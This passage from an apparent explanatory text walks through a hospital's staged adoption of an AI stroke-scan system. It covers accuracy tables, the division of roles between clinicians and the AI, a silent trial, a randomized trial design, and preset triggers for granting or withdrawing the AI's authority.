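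The hospital starts by splitting the decision into parts and classifying each with the three questions used earlier. Judging whether a scan shows a blocked artery is complicated, and a mistake can kill. Deciding whether to remove a clot from a frail 88-year-old is closer to complex, because it also depends on her wishes and her likely recovery. Reserving an ambulance is a clear task.

Next, the hospital compares the radiologists with the AI on last year's scans, using later tests to establish the truth:

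| | Blocked arteries found, of 200 | False alarms, of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 180 | 36 |
| AI alone | 184 | 144 |
| Alarm if either sees a blockage | 194 | 170 |

The AI would raise 328 alarms a year, about one a day, and 56% would be real. A false alarm costs the stroke team a few minutes, so the AI can call them by itself. It should not clear patients, because 16 of the 1,672 scans it would clear show a blockage, or about 1 in 105. A radiologist therefore still reads every scan. The resulting roles are:

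| Part of the decision | The AI's role | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| Call the stroke team | Replaces | On the loop: the neurologist can stand the team down |
| Reserve an ambulance | Augments at first, later replaces | In the loop, then on the loop |
| Rule out a blocked artery | Assists by marking the scan | In the loop: the radiologist decides |
| Give a clot-dissolving drug | Assists by listing reasons against it | In the loop: the doctor decides |
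| Transfer the patient to have the clot removed | Augments | In the loop: the neurologist approves |

The neurologist examines the patient and records her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation on transfer. When the system reserves an ambulance automatically, she needs about five minutes to notice the alert, look at the scan and cancel. The crew takes ten minutes to arrive, so she has time to do this.

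The AI also searches the patient's record for facts that don't fit a stroke. American Friends of Rambam, which supports the Haifa hospital, describes a case in which a young woman had stroke-like symptoms and Shaked flagged her recent dental surgery, a possible source of infection. A doctor can quickly check a fact like that, though one story from a supporter isn't evidence of accuracy.

The hospital then checks that regulators have authorised the program for this use. Utah's draft law might class the automatic reservation as a "directive" system, meaning one that acts before a clinician reviews the case. Such a system would need a special agreement with the state. The medical director is accountable for the AI's threshold and for staffing, and the neurologist for the treatment she chooses. To preserve their skills, radiologists read each scan before viewing the AI's marks, and the whole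 team practises without the AI every few months.

In three months of silent running, the hospital collects 500 scans, including 50 with blocked arteries. The AI finds 46 of those 50, or 92%, with a plausible range of 81% to 97%. The hospital also finds that 20 scans never reached the AI because night staff had labelled them differently. During this period, a radiologist outside the treating team immediately looks at any blockage that only the AI has reported. This makes the trial less than completely silent, but it is necessary because withholding the AI's finding could leave a patient disabled.

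For the live trial, the hospital switches the alerts on in randomly chosen weeks and measures the time from scan to specialist. If times typically vary by 20 minutes and the hospital wants to detect a 10-minute gain, each group needs about 16 × (20/10)<sup>2</sup> = 64 patients with a blocked artery, which takes about eight months. Showing that disability fell from 50% to 45% would need about 1,600 patients in each group, or 16 years, so the hospital has to rely on trials across many hospitals for that question.

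The team agrees on the triggers before the alerts go live:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 300 proposed reservations in a row would have harmed nobody (a bound of 1 in 100) | Lets the AI reserve ambulances without approval |
| A reservation leaves another emergency without an ambulance | Requires approval again the same day |
| The AI misses 9 or more of the last 50 blocked arteries | Tells staff not to rely on its marks, and investigates |
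| Neurologists catch fewer than 35 of 50 planted errors in the simulator | Redesigns the approval step and gives the AI no new authority |
| The supplier changes the model | Runs the new version silently and reviews every role in the table |
| No result arrives within five minutes | Moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list |
| The alerts save no time after a year | Switches them off |

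An AI as good as the one in the silent trial would miss nine or more of 50 by chance about 2% of the time, so the hospital will occasionally investigate when the AI has not got worse. Any neurologist on duty can take authority away from the AI at once. The medical director and the head of the stroke team must both see the log and sign before the AI gets it back.
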